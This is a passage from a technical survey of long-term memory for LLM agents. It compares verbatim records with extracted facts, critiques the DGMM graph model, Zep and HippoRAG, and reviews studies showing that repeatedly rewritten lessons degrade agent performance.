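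The best form of memory depended on how the agent searched for a solution. In beam search, which keeps only the best few partial attempts, raw records raised accuracy on questions about a knowledge graph from 7.2% to 27.5%. In Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to earlier steps and try another branch, raw records and reflections each raised it from 23.2% to 34.8%. On one set of database questions, however, accuracy was 60.8% with reflections, 47.1% with raw records and 49.0% with no memory. Extracted facts had no measurable effect on accuracy, but they shortened attempts on the database and knowledge-graph tasks by 19% to 26%, partly because agents no longer had to list the tables each time.

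These results are only suggestive. Each comparison used 49 to 89 tasks, and the raw records covered a single step while the reflections covered a whole attempt. The memory lasted for only one task. Still, the saving in steps is a benefit of extraction that measuring accuracy alone would miss.

### Testing one's own store

Since the loss varies so much between systems, a designer should measure it on the agent's own records. The designer can keep the rest of the pipeline fixed, change the stored form, and then trace each failure to the stage where it occurred.

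1. Collect questions from real requests where possible, and mark the passages in the source records that answer them. Include conditions, negations, casual dates and questions with no answer. Questions based on the extracted facts would favour extraction, since the extractor has already kept what they ask about.
2. Build three stores from the same histories: the current one, verbatim chunks with dates and speakers, and a combination of both. Use the same search, answering model, prompt and judge for all three. Run the comparison once with equal numbers of records and once with equal amounts of text.
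3. Check the test itself. Scores should collapse without any memory and recover when the model sees the marked passages. Checks of this kind helped Goyal and Ray find four bugs before their main runs.
4. Compare the stores question by question, counting those that only one of them gets right. If the counts are 12 and 5, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so the test needs more questions.

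The next step is to find out where the losses occur. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, do this by running the same questions under three conditions. The agent first works normally, with accuracy A₁. It then receives the right records from its own store, as if its search were perfect, with accuracy A₂. Finally, it receives the original evidence, with accuracy A₃. The differences estimate the loss at each stage:

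- missed in retrieval: A₂ − A₁
- lost at writing: A₃ − A₂
- misread: 100% − A₃

If the three scores were 60%, 72% and 90%, retrieval would account for 12 of the 40 lost points, writing for 18 and reading for 10. Better search could recover at most 12 points, and the designer should look first at what the extractor drops. Zhu and colleagues make their perfect search also return competing records, such as an old value beside the new one, without marking which is correct. Otherwise the test would make reading look easier than it is. They treat the results only as a guide to where to start repairs, because the stages can interact.

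A designer can trace a single failure by checking the stages in order. If the evidence is missing from the store, the failure occurred at writing. If the evidence is stored but the search did not fetch it, the failure occurred at retrieval. If the model received the evidence and its answer was still marked wrong, the model probably misread the evidence, though the judge may have made a mistake. *SAGE* (2026) uses a similar rule, assigning each error to the first stage that failed. If an agent ordered from Bolt because its only record was "user prefers Bolt", the error would count as a failure at writing, even if the agent's search was also poor.

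Asking a model to diagnose the failure in a single step works badly. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested this on 215 failures by having a model read everything the memory system had done and pick the faulty stage. The model picked the answering stage 74% of the time. The resulting repairs fixed 32% of the failures that did not involve yes/no questions, while answering again with more careful reasoning fixed 31%. Repairs based on checking one stage at a time fixed 60%.

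One example from *MemDoctor* shows why the model missed so much. The experimenters removed a figure from a record, leaving only the statement that warehouse positioning cut lead time "by a significant amount". The agent repeated the phrase, and the model found no fault when it reviewed the answer, because the answer matched the record. A separate check detected that the amount was missing from the record, and the system restored the figure from the original conversation. Detecting losses at writing therefore requires keeping the source records, at least for the histories used in the test.

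## Storing events as structured gist

The extracted facts in An's tests often lacked the dates, negations and constraints that had surrounded them. A designer can try to keep these details without keeping the text by storing each event as linked parts, with its time and source attached, and drawing no conclusions until someone asks a question. In May 2026, Dorsey and Huggins set out a detailed specification of such a memory, the Dynamic Gist-Based Memory Model (DGMM). They present it as architectural theory and report no experiment.

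### The graph

DGMM stores memory as a graph, a set of nodes joined by labelled relations. Its state at time t is

Mₜ = (Vₜ, Eₜ, S)

Vₜ is the set of nodes at that time, and Eₜ is the set of relations between them. S is the schema, which lists the types of node and the relations allowed between each pair of types. The nodes and relations grow as the agent takes in new experience, but the schema never changes, so the system can't invent a new kind of relation later. There are five core types of node:

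- **Concept:** a single event or claim, to which the other nodes attach
- **Element:** a person, thing, action or quality that appears in the event
- **Time:** when the event happened, or when the memory acquired it
- **Source:** the person, document or sensor that the content came from
- **Interaction:** the conversation or session in which it arrived

The paper's example is a nursery rhyme in which Jack and Jill fetch fresh water. Relations such as HAS_SUBJECT and HAS_ACTION link a Concept node to Elements for the people, the fetching and the water, and MODIFY_OBJECT attaches "fresh". One Time node records when the event happened (1 January 2000) and another records when the memory acquired it (15 November 2025). The Source is a Jack and Jill book.

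Each event has its own Concept node, even if two events have the same label, but two Elements with the same name are by definition the same node. A search for "Bolt" can therefore find every event that involves Bolt. However, the two Omars at the manager's firm also become one Element, unless the system gives them different names and decides at writing which one the manager meant.

### Four kinds of operation

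Dorsey and Huggins assign everything that can happen to the graph to one of four kinds of operation.

| Operation | When it runs | Effect on the stored graph |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | New experience arrives | Adds nodes and relations, and changes none |
| Consolidation | In the background | May merge, rearrange or reweight nodes, but must follow the schema and keep provenance |
| Recall | A cue arrives, such as a question | None; it selects part of the graph |
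| Analysis | After recall | None; it interprets the selected part |

The selected part is called working memory, W, and lasts only as long as the system needs it. Analysis can turn W into embeddings or statements, but these don't enter long-term memory unless the system ingests them as new experience.

The paper does not specify how recall should search. It gives five axioms that any method must satisfy:

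- **R1:** W is part of Mₜ, so recall adds nothing that the memory does not hold.
- **R2:** If something in memory matches the cue, recall returns something.
- **R3:** At least two different cues produce different results.
- **R4:** Recall generally returns less than the whole memory.
- **R5:** Recall leaves the memory unchanged.

R5 is a useful safeguard because it prevents a system from rewriting a record each time it reads one. But the axioms are a weak standard for search. Suppose the agent checks whether it may order from Bolt, and recall returns only the Element node named "Bolt". A method that worked this way for every cue could satisfy all five axioms without returning anything about the Leeds supplier or Omar.

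Dorsey and Huggins sketch searches by period, Source, Interaction or shared Elements, which a system can combine. They allow embeddings only after recall, which avoids fixing in advance which records count as similar. This restriction also leaves unclear how a system asked about "changing vendors" would find an event stored under "move" and "supplier".

### The Project X example

In the paper's main example, the system first ingests an internal document's claim that Project X succeeded, and later an outside analyst's report that it ran late. Each claim gets its own Concept node, with its own Source, Time and Interaction, so the second does not overwrite the first. Both nodes link to the same Element for Project X.

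If someone then asks what happened with Project X, recall returns both claims, and the system may conclude that the project succeeded at first and ran into delays later. If the question is about recent risks, recall favours the analyst's report, and the system may answer that Project X has recent delivery risks. Neither question changes the stored graph.

In the example, a memory that kept only the latest status would have lost the internal document's claim, and with it any sign that the two sources might conflict.

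But the first answer is doubtful because it treats the two times in the example as the order of events, when they are the times the system took in the claims. Projects more often run late and then succeed, or the firm and the analyst may disagree about what counts as success. DGMM can store an event's date separately from its acquisition date, so a careful reader could avoid this mistake if the sources gave the dates. "Succeeded" might also be the system's own interpretation. If the document had said that Project X "passed its review", a reader would need those words to judge how successful it was.

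### What the proofs establish

The persistence proposition states that, if memory grows only by ingestion, every node and relation present at an earlier time is still present later:

V₁ ⊆ V₂ and E₁ ⊆ E₂

The proof restates the design rule that ingestion adds things and never removes them. It is correct, but it can't show that a particular program follows the rule. Engineers can test that by saving a snapshot of the graph and checking later that everything in it is still there.

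When consolidation merges two Concept nodes, a new node replaces the originals. Dorsey and Huggins's proposition, that access to earlier experience can be lost only through what recall selects, therefore holds only until the first merge.

A separate proposition is that consolidation preserves provenance. The merged node keeps every Source and Interaction of the originals, and either keeps their Times or replaces them with a broader period that covers them. The proof again relies on the model's rules, which allow only consolidations that meet these conditions.

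Information can still be lost under these rules. Suppose the warehouse log records a late delivery from the Leeds supplier on 20 February, and Omar reports another on 20 March. The merged node has both sources and both dates, but doesn't itself show which source goes with which date. The system could recover this only if the Interaction nodes had their own links to sources and dates. The system may also replace the two dates with "February to March". The manager's instruction of 3 March depends on whether the supplier slips *again*, and that range doesn't show whether any delay came after 3 March.

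The rule for deciding which events to merge has a more basic fault. Dorsey and Huggins define two Concepts v₁ and v₂ as equivalent when they link to the same set of Elements:

Elements(v₁) = Elements(v₂)

The system may then replace them with one node, v*, and add up the weights of their links to each Element e:

w(v*, e) = w(v₁, e) + w(v₂, e)

The comparison ignores each Element's role. "Jack pushed Jill" and "Jill pushed Jack" both link to Jack, Jill and pushing, so it treats them as equivalent. The merged node has heavier links to all three, as if the evidence had grown stronger, but no longer shows who pushed whom. A purchasing agent could merge "Bolt undercut the Leeds supplier" with "the Leeds supplier undercut Bolt" in the same way.

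A simple repair is to compare pairs of role and Element, so that (subject, Jack) differs from (subject, Jill). The fault does not invalidate the design, because the paper presents its rule as only one acceptable policy and leaves others to later work. However, the faulty merge satisfies the only two constraints that DGMM places on consolidation, which are to follow the schema and keep every source, so those constraints are evidently too weak to protect the meaning of an event.

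### Encoding the instruction about Bolt

The paper's examples are all statements that something happened. The manager's sentence is an instruction: "If the Leeds supplier slips again, move us to Bolt, but check with Omar first." A natural attempt to encode it uses three Concepts:

1. The Leeds supplier (subject), slip (action), again (modifier)
2. The agent (subject), move orders to (action), Bolt (object)
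3. The agent (subject), check with (action), Omar (object), first (modifier)

All three Concepts link to the manager as Source, to 3 March as Time and to the same Interaction. The "if" has no obvious place, because none of the relations that Dorsey and Huggins name makes one Concept a condition of another or requires one action to come before another. Stored this way, the instruction looks like a record of three things that happened. A search for events that share the Element "Bolt" returns only the second Concept, which is about as misleading as "user prefers Bolt". A search by Interaction returns all three, but the agent would still have to guess how they are related.

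A designer could attach a modifier named "if the Leeds supplier slips again", but that works only by putting a piece of the original wording in a node's label. The designer could instead add relations such as CONDITION_OF and REQUIRED_BEFORE. This seems consistent with DGMM, which Dorsey and Huggins say designers can extend with further kinds of context, such as emotion and place. But the schema is fixed once the agent is running, so the designer has to foresee the need for these relations beforehand.

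*HGP* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives procedures their own structure, a rule tree whose nodes are conditions, actions and intermediate goals. Its example is a rule to check the risk of bleeding if someone combines aspirin with another anti-inflammatory painkiller. The manager's instruction would fit this structure easily, but a small classifier first has to identify it as a procedure rather than an event or a preference, passing uncertain cases to a language model. If the instruction is misclassified, it goes into the wrong part of memory, where later searches may miss it. HGP has a node for the condition because it interprets more at writing than DGMM does.

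### Whether structured gist is already an interpretation

In Dorsey and Huggins's account, meaning arises at recall, and stored gist doesn't depend on how anyone expressed it. But a system must parse an event before it can store a subject, an action and an object, and parsing is interpretation. DGMM takes in experience that something else has already parsed, so the parsing falls outside its four operations. This is largely why ingestion can appear to involve no interpretation. Dorsey and Huggins also say that DGMM never stores propositions, but a node that links Project X to success is effectively a proposition.

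Parsing errors can leave no trace. In the manager's message "Omar told the Bolt rep he was off the account," "he" could be Omar or the rep. If the parser wrongly picks the rep, the graph stores an event with the correct source and date and no sign that the message was ambiguous. An auditor can see that the claim came from the manager but not what the manager wrote, so examining the records won't reveal the error unless the firm also kept the original message.

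The paper's appeal to human memory doesn't remove this difficulty. Dorsey and Huggins cite research in which people store compressed, gist-like traces and reconstruct the rest at recall. They say this systematically distorts memories in favour of what is predictable over what is literally accurate. That may suit a brain, but an agent that places orders needs the literal details, and text takes little space to store. Fuzzy-trace theory doesn't support storing gist alone either, since it holds that people form verbatim traces alongside gist ones.

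The best reply is that DGMM interprets much less at writing than ordinary extraction does. The manager's message and its context are usually enough to work out who "he" is, but not which parts of the message will matter in June. A system that parses at writing but postpones judgments of relevance therefore makes fewer guesses, and it settles early only what it is best placed to settle then. It also keeps the date, source and session, and doesn't have to choose between conflicting accounts.

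Comparison with *Text2Mem* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a design from the other camp, supports this reply. *Text2Mem* defines a command language for agent memory in which the system interprets a text before indexing it. The system identifies the people and dates the text refers to, extracts tasks and decisions, and sets a priority and a lifespan. If a user asks it to remember the key points of a meeting, it stores the decisions and the dated tasks with their owners. DGMM also needs names and dates settled at writing, so the two designs are more similar than the papers' rhetoric suggests. The main difference is that DGMM does not have to select the key points.

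A weaker version of the central claim is therefore defensible. With DGMM, an agent can wait until recall to decide what matters and whom to believe, but it must work out what the words mean and whom they refer to when it stores an event.

### Tests of similar systems

Other researchers have built and tested memories that resemble DGMM. In *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes gists, which are short dated sentences about events, and facts, which are subject-predicate-object triples with optional dates. Like DGMM, REMem keeps contradictory records side by side. The agent can search repeatedly, filter records by date and follow links between them.

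On LoCoMo, REMem answered 76.2% of questions correctly. It scored 74.1% without the triples, but only 48.9% without the gist sentences. The triples are the part of REMem most like DGMM's subjects, actions and objects, so DGMM's events may also be a poor substitute for sentences. The result doesn't test this directly, because DGMM's events also include modifiers, sources and sessions.

On LoCoMo, a version of REMem that searched only once scored 77.5%, slightly better than the 73.0% for a plain search over the original messages. That plain search fetched ten separate messages without their surroundings, so it was a weaker comparison than the chunks An used. The gap was much larger on Test of Time, a benchmark of reasoning about dates. REMem scored 93.1% when the agent could search repeatedly with its tools, but 72.5% with a single search, barely above the 70.3% for the best plain search over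 original text. Most of the gain came from the extra work at recall, although the stored dates helped make that work possible.

Zhou and Han (2025), in *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, object to triples for a similar reason. Their example is Bob's five-day trip to Tokyo for a symposium in March 2024. Stored as triples, the trip becomes separate records of who attended, where Bob stayed, for how long, and where and when the symposium took place, which a search has to find and recombine. Their system, EMem, stores the trip as one sentence, with a date and the numbers of the conversation turns that support it.

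With GPT-4o-mini, the fuller version of EMem answered 77.9% of 470 LongMemEval-S questions correctly, compared with 55.0% when the same model read the whole history. It scored only 32.2% on questions about users' preferences, against 46.7% for Nemori, a system that writes narrative episodes first and then draws general knowledge from them. There were only 30 such questions, but the gap was wider with GPT-4.1-mini (50.0% against 86.7%). Zhou and Han explain that their extractor looks for factual, event-like content and can drop attitudes and matters of style. DGMM may have the same weakness, because a memory built from events may leave out whatever the parser does not recognise as an event.

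EMem's turn numbers link to the original conversation, which offers some protection against parsing errors as long as that conversation still exists. *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026) requires its extracting model to give the first and last turns behind every record. DGMM's Source and Interaction nodes identify the speaker and the session, but the specification does not require a link to the original words.

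### Zep and HippoRAG

Dorsey and Huggins name two systems, Zep and HippoRAG, as the closest precedents for DGMM. They say that both ground memory in time, but that both treat provenance as mere metadata and fix an interpretation at ingestion that no one can revisit without changing the store. The systems' own papers support only part of this account.

Zep does keep its sources. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe a graph with three layers. The lowest is a "non-lossy data store" of episodes, which are the raw messages or data. The middle layer holds people, things and facts that a language model extracts from the episodes, and the top layer holds summaries of related groups. Links run in both directions between facts and episodes, so a system can trace a fact back to its source and quote it. Zep's current documentation, in *Context Graph overview*, also describes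 source episodes as part of the graph. Someone could therefore reinterpret an old message without altering anything.

The evidence better supports Dorsey and Huggins on what happens in normal use. Zep's search returns dated facts and summaries, not episodes. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), which tested Zep's open-source engine, Graphiti, also found that searches returned facts the engine had composed instead of raw content. The answering model therefore reads an interpretation made at writing, even though the original is one link away. Rasmussen and colleagues did not test those links. Using Zep instead of the full history raised GPT-4o's accuracy on LongMemEval-S from 60.2% to 71.2%, but lowered it from 94.6% to 80.4% on questions about what the assistant had said. The assistant's messages were among the stored episodes, so reading them might have recovered some of those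 answers.

Zep also handles conflict differently from DGMM. When a language model flags a new fact as contradicting an old one, Zep marks the old fact as having ended when the new one began. If it flagged the two claims about Project X as contradictory, the internal document's claim would remain in the graph with an end date. This works for a change of address, where the newer fact is usually right, but it is a poor way to record a disagreement because it resolves it in favour of the later account.

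The description of *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) is less accurate, because the system uses extracted triples only to find passages of the original text. If someone asks which Stanford professor studies Alzheimer's disease, the system finds the nodes for "Stanford" and "Alzheimer's" and spreads a score outwards from them through the graph. A professor connected to both gets a high score, even if no single passage mentions both. The system then ranks the passages by the scores of the phrases they contain, and the answering model reads the highest-ranked ones. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining passages, the top five results contained 89.1% of the relevant passages, compared with 68.2% for the best standard search. On the less demanding HotpotQA, HippoRAG did slightly worse than that search.

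HippoRAG's graph contains phrases and the relations between them, with no separate structure for time. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) introduces HippoRAG's successor, HippoRAG 2, which integrates passages more deeply. Shu and colleagues, whose team includes HippoRAG's lead author, say that HippoRAG 2 does not model time or events.

| | DGMM | Zep | HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Not stored | Stored as episodes | Stored as passages |
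| What the answering model reads | Part of the graph | Dated facts and summaries | Original passages |
| Time | Dates of events and of acquisition | Dates of events and of storage | Not in the graph |
| Conflicting claims | Both stand | The newer one ends the older | Both passages remain |

HippoRAG's use of triples suggests adding a sixth type of node to DGMM's schema for the original passage, with a link to it from every Concept. Recall could then search by role, date or source and return the manager's own words along with the parsed event. This would satisfy R1, because the passage would be part of the memory. Parsing errors would still do harm, and Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues trace most of HippoRAG's mistakes to the extraction of names and triples. But a bad parse would mainly make the passage harder to find, and anyone who found it could see that "he" might have meant Omar.

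## Generalising from records without overwriting them

A store of events grows with every task, but it gives an agent little direct help with tasks unlike those already recorded. Suppose the purchasing agent has logs of 200 orders. Most are repetitive, but in three of them a new supplier confirmed an order and then missed the date. The lesson "with a new supplier, get a dispatch date before cancelling the old order" is shorter than the three logs and applies to suppliers that don't appear in them. Agents consolidate records to keep the store manageable and to apply experience to new tasks.

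Usually, after each batch of tasks, a model reads the new logs together with its existing lessons, then adds some lessons and merges or rewords others. The revised set replaces the old one, and the agent uses it for the next batch. The model doesn't return to the earlier logs, so each revision can lose more detail, and a mistaken lesson becomes part of the input to the next revision.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the loop under conditions that should have favoured it. They either used logs of tasks that an agent had already solved or supplied the correct solutions.

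### One pass or a stream of updates

In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, lessons that a model updated batch by batch scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower than lessons it wrote in one pass over the same logs. Writing lessons separately for each type of task worked better than mixing the types.

Streamed lessons often helped at first. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a method that distils routines from logs had a success rate of 0.64 with 8 examples but only 0.20 with 128, the same as with no memory. A designer who tested either memory only early on would have concluded that it worked.

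Zhang and colleagues built ARC-AGI Stream to see where the lessons went wrong. It is a series of puzzles in which a model writes a program that turns one coloured grid into another. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven changes, such as recolouring or shifting them. The researchers know which rule each puzzle uses, so they can tell when a model merges puzzles that don't belong together.

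The experiment used 19 problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through them repeatedly, revising its lessons after each problem with the correct solution in view. By the tenth round it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). With lessons written in one pass, it solved 18. The paper's abstract gives 54% as GPT-5.4's failure rate on these problems, but the body gives about 54% as its accuracy, which is consistent with 10 of 19.

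The perfect starting score makes the fall look larger than it was, because the experimenters chose problems the model had solved, perhaps sometimes by luck. Over ten repeats, the model averaged 70.0% with the one-pass lessons and 55.8% with the streamed lessons. A larger test used 33 problems that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in ten runs |
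|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The 33 in the top row follows from how the experimenters chose the problems. The drop from 55.1% to 38.5% is better evidence, since the model had lessons in both cases. In the second row, 11 problems are at zero, so the other 22 must have averaged about 83%. The early lessons therefore made the model more reliable on some problems and unable to solve others.

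Stronger models and more freedom to edit memory didn't prevent the decline. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 50 problems each, giving them a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete its own memory.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

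Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its score without memory, although a caption in the paper says every model fell to or below that baseline. Each peak is the best of several checkpoints, so luck probably inflates it, and GPT-5.5's peak was only one problem above its starting score. Even so, after 400 steps of experience, three of the four models did no better than they had without memory.

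Prompt length doesn't explain the losses, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points. Automatically tuning the prompt raised the score with degraded lessons from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the best prompt included instructions to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicted with the examples.

### Which part of the update does the damage

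Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. The table gives its accuracy on new problems after 400 examples, one per update. Without memory, it scored 38.6%.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite its lessons freely | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not reword them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
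| Keep the solved examples and write no lessons | 76.6% |

A ban on rewording recovered 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the top and bottom rows by itself, and 20.8 when the model could also delete. The paper's text credits the ban with recovering most of the gap. Hiding the earlier lessons recovered 26.8 points, which suggests that old mistakes were shaping new lessons. The three middle rows appear to come from single runs, so their exact order is uncertain.

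Hiding earlier lessons from the model is impractical because it then can't avoid repeating them. With eight examples per update, its store grew to nearly five times as many entries and eventually overflowed the context window. Updating less often is more practical. The model reached 59.0% when it had to consolidate 32 examples at a time, compared with 43.2% when it had to do so after every example.

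### How lessons go wrong

One cause is grouping experiences that don't belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 tasks from all six families ten times and ended with a single lesson, which was to find a frame, keep the objects inside it and hollow them out. It then followed this lesson on a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour, and got none of the ten test grids right, though it got all ten right without memory. The model could distinguish the families when it had time. When it was free to keep examples, it eventually held some from all six families, but only after seeing 568 examples.

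Another cause is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. GPT-5-mini rewrote a lesson 50 times while seeing one task, which was to recolour the largest object. The first version included "max size", but the last version replaced this with the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which no longer specifies size. For the purchasing agent, "check with Omar before moving orders to Bolt" could become "check with Omar before changing supplier" and finally "check with Omar".

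*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports a related kind of drift in stored events. Over repeated rounds of extraction and consolidation, memories increasingly misstated when events happened and whether those events were planned, uncertain or complete. For example, "Move us to Bolt if the Leeds supplier slips" could become "moved to Bolt".

Lessons can also become too narrow. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model tasks from one family, it still solved exact repeats but did badly on simple variations. The lessons had come to describe the particular examples instead of the method for solving them.

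### Keeping the episodes

ARC-AGI Stream has one store for solved examples, called episodes, and another for lessons. At each step a model can retain an episode, delete an entry, or consolidate episodes into a lesson. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies: forcing the model to consolidate every time and discard the episodes, letting it choose, and allowing it only to retain or delete.

The policy with no lessons did as well as or better than the one that let the model choose, and both generally did better than forced consolidation. A model that read only its lessons did no better than one without memory. However, the abstract's claim that free choice doubles accuracy doesn't hold in the ten-run comparison of batch sizes, where free choice did better than forced consolidation with one example per update (49.0% against 43.2%) but worse with eight (39.8% against 47.8%) and with 32 (55.4%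 against 59.0%). Letting the model choose is therefore a weaker safeguard than preserving the episodes.

Results on agent-task benchmarks are mostly consistent with this. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 51.6% of tasks without memory, 91.1% with all the logs in its context and 75.3% with the best of three consolidation methods. A caption describes such logs as summarised, so the comparison seems to be between separate and merged records rather than between verbatim text and gist. In ARC-AGI Stream, solutions stored as natural language scored 70.4%, close to the 76.6% for the original code, and neither score declined over time. In these tasks, keeping episodes separate may matter more than keeping their exact wording.

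Giving the model fewer logs costs some accuracy. With only 16 ALFWorld logs, the same model's success rate fell to 76.8%.

Keeping the logs also doesn't protect an agent that continues to read bad lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty lesson can come back after it is deleted. The agent acts on the lesson, its log records the action, and a model that later reads the log draws the same lesson again.

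Their remedy is to keep the logs and outcomes, write any guidance for the task at hand, and discard it afterwards. Averaged over three benchmarks and three models, this approach succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, against 53.5% with logs alone, 49.0% with stored lessons and 49.3% with both, so the agent still benefited from generalising. In four direct comparisons, discarding the guidance beat storing it by 3.3 to 28.0 points. Errors can still return through the logs, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

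### When lessons beat logs

Lessons help more than raw records when the new task differs from the old ones. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent memories only from other benchmarks. Across six benchmarks, GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of tasks without memory, 53.4% with raw logs, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with general insights. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as writing a quick test before submitting a fix. With raw logs, the agent sometimes copied commands that didn't work in the new setting.

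The gap between insights and raw logs is small, at most about 15 tasks per benchmark, with no more than 100 tasks in each. Insights also sometimes did harm, for instance by giving the agent false confidence in a superficial check. A model wrote these insights once, in advance, so the result supports generalising but not repeated rewriting.

In *Learning How to Remember*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model to turn logs into structured lessons, rewarding lessons that led to quick success on later tasks. In unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, an agent using Qwen3-8B succeeded on 80.6% of tasks with these lessons and 72.4% with raw logs. In ScienceWorld, it scored 19.2 without memory, 17.6 with raw logs and 29.2 with the lessons. But the system keeps the raw logs, and when a task arrives it fetches the relevant ones and turns them into lessons. The results are therefore better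 evidence for skilled generalisation at recall than for overwriting records.

When Liang and colleagues applied lessons from ALFWorld to BabyAI, a grid world with different actions, detailed lessons lowered success by 3.1 points and more abstract ones raised it by 1.0. How general a lesson should be therefore depends on how much later tasks differ from the one it came from, and the writer doesn't yet know what those tasks will be.

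Agents that continually update themselves can also improve overall. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for doing this on sequences of changing tasks. Average accuracy ended 1.4 to 3.7 points above its starting level, but learning one kind of task often lowered performance on another.

### The argument against lookup alone

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that an agent with only an external store never really learns from experience. The stored text may improve its answers, but the model's weights stay the same. They compare such an agent to a person who writes lessons in a diary and can use them only by opening it at the right page, whereas someone who has absorbed a lesson can use it anywhere.

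They support this with a theorem about new combinations. Suppose a field has k concepts and the agent must handle every pair of them, of which there are N = k(k − 1)/2. The store contains correct answers for n pairs. For any other pair, the model has to work from retrieved examples, and it is right at most a fraction a of the time. Its overall accuracy is then at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If a, the accuracy on pairs without a stored answer, is 60%, reaching 90% accuracy overall requires stored answers for three-quarters of the pairs, or about 3,700. The number of stored answers needed grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts. If a model instead learns the rule for combining concepts in its weights, the number of examples it needs depends on the rule's complexity and may be far smaller.

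The argument depends on a. If the model can work out the rule from a few retrieved examples, a reaches the target and the theorem sets no limit. Xu and colleagues accept this, and also that a written rule can generalise well whenever the agent retrieves it. They report no experiment comparing the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing power.

So the theorem doesn't support replacing logs with rewritten lessons, because a lesson in a text file is as much a memo as the log it came from. Xu and colleagues would keep episodes in an outside store and add a separate process for training the model on selected ones, so an agent that had discarded its episodes would have little to train on. The process would record where each training example came from, save earlier versions of the model and block updates that make it worse.

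### When to consolidate and what to keep

The results favour keeping the original episodes whenever an agent derives a lesson from them. An agent should write a lesson only when several episodes clearly belong to the same kind of task and the lesson would change what the agent does next. Waiting also saves model calls because, as Li and Tao point out, reflections need an extra call for each attempt and raw logs need none. The model should write the lesson from the episodes in one pass. When new episodes accumulate, it should rebuild or delete the lesson instead of rewording it.

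Each lesson needs links to its episodes, a statement of when it applies and, as Ding and colleagues advise, the names, dates and identifiers that a later search will use. For the purchasing agent, "Omar approved three changes of supplier in March, while the usual approver was on leave" is a safer lesson than "Omar approves changes of supplier".

A lesson that helped once may still do harm elsewhere, so it should pass a test before the agent relies on it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, store each candidate lesson with its condition of use, the change in behaviour, the expected effect and a way to check it. They then try it temporarily on three sets of cases:

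- 8 where it should help
- 16 chosen to expose overgeneralisation
- 16 that the agent already handles well

If a useful lesson fails only in some identifiable circumstances, the system narrows its condition once and tests it again.

In one run, 104 of 380 candidate lessons passed. Another 101 were useful enough on the first set but failed the other requirements. On average, they failed 22.8% of the cases designed to expose overgeneralisation. A system that checked only for improvement would have kept them. When Tang and colleagues removed the overgeneralisation cases from the test, the share of kept lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

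The test takes a lot of work, since the agent must attempt about 40 cases both with and without each lesson, and it needs a reliable check of success. Replacing that check with a language model's judgment lowered average task completion in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, from 78.8% to 74.1%. A purchasing agent could replay old orders in a simulation, but many lessons about colleagues and preferences can't be tested this way. For those, it is safer to keep the separate episodes or have a person approve the lesson.

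### Signs that a lesson has decayed

Falling performance on old tasks is the clearest sign. Chen and colleagues measure forgetting as

F = max(0, accuracy just after learning a task − accuracy now)

Chen and colleagues gave an agent tasks in which it had to ask the user for missing details, followed by tasks that penalised unnecessary questions. One method rewrote a shared section of the agent's instructions as it went. Its accuracy on the first kind of task rose 15.5 points above the starting level during practice but ended only 2.5 points above it, so F, the drop from the peak, was 13.0 points. They also measure interference, which is how far accuracy falls below the starting level on tasks the agent hasn't yet practised. Interference suggests that the agent is applying a lesson too broadly.

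Some warning signs are visible in the text. A lesson may have lost an "if", an "unless", a name or a date, or it may describe a plan as something that happened. The store may also have shrunk to one or two lessons covering many kinds of task.

To test a suspect lesson, the designer can rerun a sample of tasks with the lesson, without it, and with its source episodes instead. The sample should include tasks the lesson isn't meant for. If the agent does better without the lesson, the designer should withdraw it. If the episodes help but the lesson doesn't, the model summarised useful experience badly, and the designer should rebuild the lesson from those episodes.

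## Interpreting records at recall

An agent that has to rebuild a lesson from its episodes whenever new ones accumulate could instead store only the episodes and generalise when a task calls for it. This requires separate episodes to yield a general answer that was never stored, which a computer model of human memory showed to be possible in the 1980s.

### A generalisation that nobody stored

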